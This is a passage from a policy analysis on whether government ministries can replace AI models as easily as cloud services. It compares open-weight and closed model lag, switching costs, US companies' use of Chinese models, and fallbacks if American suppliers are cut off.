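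Chavez hopes the two approaches could be reconciled. If the United States attached Chavez's proposed limits to selected exports, the Commission would have grounds to admit the American suppliers to its middle levels. The EU proposal as drafted leaves little room for that. A country qualifies for level 3 only if it has no measures that could compel a supplier to disrupt its service, whereas Chavez's limits would restrict only when the United States may use such measures. The deal would work only if the European Parliament and the Council accepted a credible promise not to use a power as equivalent to not having it.

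## Whether AI models are easier to replace than cloud services

The European Commission's proposed ownership tests leave out the AI model itself. That would matter little if ministries could change models easily, and there are good reasons to think they can. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models of similar ability, and programmers send requests to all of them in much the same way. Open-weight models follow a few months behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a worry in the industry that cheap, capable open models will turn AI into a commodity. That would devastate developers' profit margins but benefit governments buying AI. It would also make departments' experience with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft a poor guide to what to expect from AI suppliers.

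A department facing a price rise needs a replacement model that does the work about as well as the old one, that it can move to in a reasonable time, and that someone has enough computing power to run. If the supplier's home government might cut off the old model, the replacement must also be outside that government's control.

### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older closed one. Epoch had earlier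 found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a similar result, counting how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A ministry that chose Ergo to avoid a Chinese model would therefore have a model almost three months further behind the frontier.

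Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. The first reason should concern a ministry, because its letters and case files are not in any public benchmark. The second matters less, because a ministry cannot buy an unreleased model.

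The gap between open-weight models and the frontier is larger for some kinds of work. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3 that month. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32 per cent on a test of writing attack code, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

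Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber capabilities that closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British and Epoch AI figures come from different tests, so they do not show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October.

A department that summarises letters would lose little by using a model four months behind the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that both open and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and its claim appears to rest on the length of task that a model completes half the time, whereas a benefits office needs a far higher success rate. A team defending a power grid with a model six months behind the frontier could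 face attackers who have a stronger one.

### What a department has to redo

AI models have similar interfaces, so a programmer may need to change only an address, an access key and a few lines of code to send questions to a different model. The rest of the work depends on what the department has built around the old model. A chatbot that answers questions from public web pages is fairly simple to move, as Britain's GOV.UK Chat showed when it switched from OpenAI's models to Claude. An *agent*, a model that carries out a series of actions with other software, might handle a benefit claim by opening a file, checking a payment record, asking the claimant for a document and drafting a decision.

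| Part of the system | Chatbot using public web pages | Agent handling benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (written instructions to the model) | Adjust a few | Rewrite instructions for many separate steps |
| Evaluations (test cases with known answers) | Rerun a set of questions | Rerun whole cases, including rare and disputed ones |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on the department's examples) | Often none | Repeat the training and test the result |
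| Connections to other software | Check that search still works | Check every action the agent can take |
| Security approval | Limited, since the pages are public | Extensive, since the agent reads personal data and changes records |
| Staff habits | Users may notice little | Caseworkers learn where the new model makes mistakes |

Small differences between models also matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim takes 20 steps and errors at each step are independent. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 82 per cent of claims without a mistake, while one that is right 97 per cent of the time will complete only 54 per cent. Someone asking a chatbot one question would hardly notice the difference, but the department might have to keep the less accurate model out of service until engineers had fixed the steps it handled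 badly.

A department would have to do some of the work in the table even if it stayed with its supplier, because developers retire old models and it must then adjust its prompts and repeat its tests for the successor. Switching adds only the extra work of moving to a different company's model, as it did when Munich had to replace an expiring version of Windows anyway. A department that owns its test cases and training examples can use them with any supplier, but it can't take a closed model's fine-tuned parameters with it and would have to pay for that training again.

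### American companies and Chinese models

Private companies already replace one model with another to save money. In July 2026, a million *tokens* of output, about 750,000 words, cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable model, $15 with Kimi K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). List prices exaggerate the saving if a cheaper model needs more attempts, but the cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its actual AI spending by moving more of its employees to Kimi and GLM models.

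The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examines three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives, released it on 20 November. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot AI.

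Evidence that the delivery company DoorDash gave the committees suggests that the difficulty of replacing an AI model depends on how it is used. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

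DoorDash had a reason to say its use of Chinese technology was easy to reverse, since the chairmen were investigating that use. A ministry would probably also need more time than a delivery company to get security approval and check that decisions were lawful. Even so, six months is much less than the two to three years Rijkswaterstaat expected to spend replacing VMware.

Buyers often switch models for only some of their work. Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 both gave DoorDash's research lab better results at lower cost than its previous Anthropic models, according to Quartz (2026). The company gives Kimi what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". A buyer that divides its work this way already has staff who know the second model's faults, so it can believably threaten to move more work even if it never leaves its first supplier completely.

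In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen warn that foreign technology spreads because it is cheap and works well, and that removing it "then takes years" and costs taxpayers billions of dollars. They illustrate this pattern with Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment and DJI drones, and believe it is emerging again in AI. They write only that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, nevertheless reports the years and billions as a forecast for AI models.

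Even if one model can be replaced in months, replacing models across a whole economy could take years, because someone has to find them first. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, so a search of their contracts would not have revealed their use of Chinese models. The public learned which model Composer 2 was built on only after an independent developer identified it. The American government had a similar difficulty when it tried to remove Anthropic's models from its own systems.

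The chairmen want the US government to support American open-weight models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger of Chinese ones. But their account of the developers' strategy fits Klemperer's pattern of early discounts and later price rises. They say that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can keep using the version it has already downloaded, so the developer's bargaining power comes from future versions.

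### Leicht's forecast of scarce access

The evidence on prices is reassuring only if anyone who can pay will be able to buy. In *Cut Off*, Leicht forecasts that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective, for three reasons that reinforce one another.

Security is the first reason developers will restrict access to their models. They will not offer most customers models that could help attackers or bioweapon designers, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. They will also demand more proof of customers' identities to prevent *distillation*, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers.

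Computing power also limits how many customers an AI developer can serve. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but each additional user of a frontier model uses scarce chips. A large market therefore has less influence over an AI developer than it had over Microsoft. Greater efficiency does not solve this, because it makes older models cheaper while the newest ones keep getting more expensive.

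Finally, Leicht expects the American government to use its control over releases for other purposes, as it does in trade disputes. In Leicht's forecast, a new model goes first to American security agencies, then to trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, and later to customers who pass strict checks. Most others get only a limited product, such as a chatbot, and receive full access when the next generation is already on its way.

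Leicht made this forecast before the June 2026 withdrawal, and later events partly support it. Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing it only in September. But Fable 5, the version for general use, was back on sale in less than three weeks. So far the forecast has been more accurate for the strongest tools for finding software weaknesses than for the models that most ministries use.

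Those who expect AI to be abundant reply that competition will prevent scarcity, because customers will use open-weight models if American developers ration access or charge too much. Any company with enough chips can offer these models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American host of such models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March 2026, although the two figures are from different months. Mozilla also notes that the US government debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

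This reply is convincing for models a few months old, but it has two weaknesses. Leicht attributes part of the success of followers such as DeepSeek to distillation, and the House chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers harvesting answers from American models through fraudulent accounts. If American developers stopped this, open-weight models might fall further behind. How much further is unclear, because nobody outside the companies that build them knows how much their progress depends on distillation.

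Open weights also do not increase the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Chinese developers are selling at a loss, so their low prices do not prove that supply is keeping up.

A government would need a good deal of equipment to run its own copy of a leading model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If each took up half a byte, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes and need at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. One copy on eight chips could serve only a limited number of officials at once. Models that match older levels of performance are much cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

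The harder problem is getting chips in time. After an ordinary price rise, a department can rent them whenever it is ready to switch. But if an order shut off every American model on the same day, thousands of organisations would look for chips at once, and a department that had not reserved any might not get them.

### Two suppliers under one government

Buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI is a sensible protection against a price rise by either, but it does not protect a ministry from an American order that covers both. Suppose, with invented figures, that each supplier has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming unusable for its own reasons, and that there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an order to all American suppliers. A ministry with one supplier then has about a 6 per cent chance of losing its service in a given year. A second American supplier reduces that to about 1.2 per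 cent and a third to about 1 per cent. Adding more American suppliers cannot reduce it below 1 per cent.

Whether a customer can switch to another American supplier therefore depends on whether the order names a product or the customer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department named two models from one developer, so customers could switch to OpenAI. Sanctions on the International Criminal Court name the court itself and bind every American company, so a second American supplier would not help it.

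Each fallback in the table could help if one supplier raised its prices. If the United States ordered all its companies to stop serving the customer, the outcome would depend on the fallback.

| Fallback | After an order to all American companies | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second American hosted model | Stops | Both suppliers may be short of chips |
| Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud | Stops, because the host must obey | The host can raise its price |
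| American open-weight model on the government's own servers | The existing copy can keep running | No assurance of new versions |
| Chinese open-weight model on the government's own servers | The existing copy can keep running, and new versions may follow | Dependence on Chinese developers |

UK AISI points out that a developer cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model once it is in use. This is a stronger protection than any contract for a hosted model. The protection weakens over time, because a copy that is four months behind on the day of the order will be 16 months behind a year later if nothing replaces it.

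Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable and "more politically exposed" fallback than people commonly assume. Most of the best ones are Chinese. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the House chairmen used, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. If Washington agrees, foreign companies that sell to the American government might have to stop using Chinese models, and allied ministries could face pressure to do the same.

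Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A government that moved from American to Chinese developers could lose access to new versions because of a decision in Washington or Beijing. It would also have to check the code these models write, since researchers found that some produced less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

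### When the cloud comparison holds

In bargaining over price, AI models are most like cloud services where a department has built agents into its case handling with tools that only one supplier offers. The comparison is much weaker for a chatbot, or for any system whose builders own their test cases and regularly try a second model. In the earlier hypothetical example, if such preparation cut the cost of switching from £30 million to £1 million, the highest price the supplier could charge before switching saved money would fall from £18 million to £12.2 million a year.

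The easiest way to change AI models can still deepen a department's reliance on its cloud company. Large cloud companies sell models from several developers, so a department may be able to switch models under its existing cloud contract, without moving its stored files. This gives the department more bargaining power over the developer but makes its work harder to move to another cloud company.

In a cut-off, the comparison with cloud services holds whenever the replacement depends on a company that must obey the same government, even if switching would take only an afternoon. It fails only if the department already has a tested open-weight model, chips that no American company controls, and staff who can run both. A department that began preparing after the cut-off order might need six months or more to replace its most deeply embedded systems, and it would be competing with other buyers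 for the chips.
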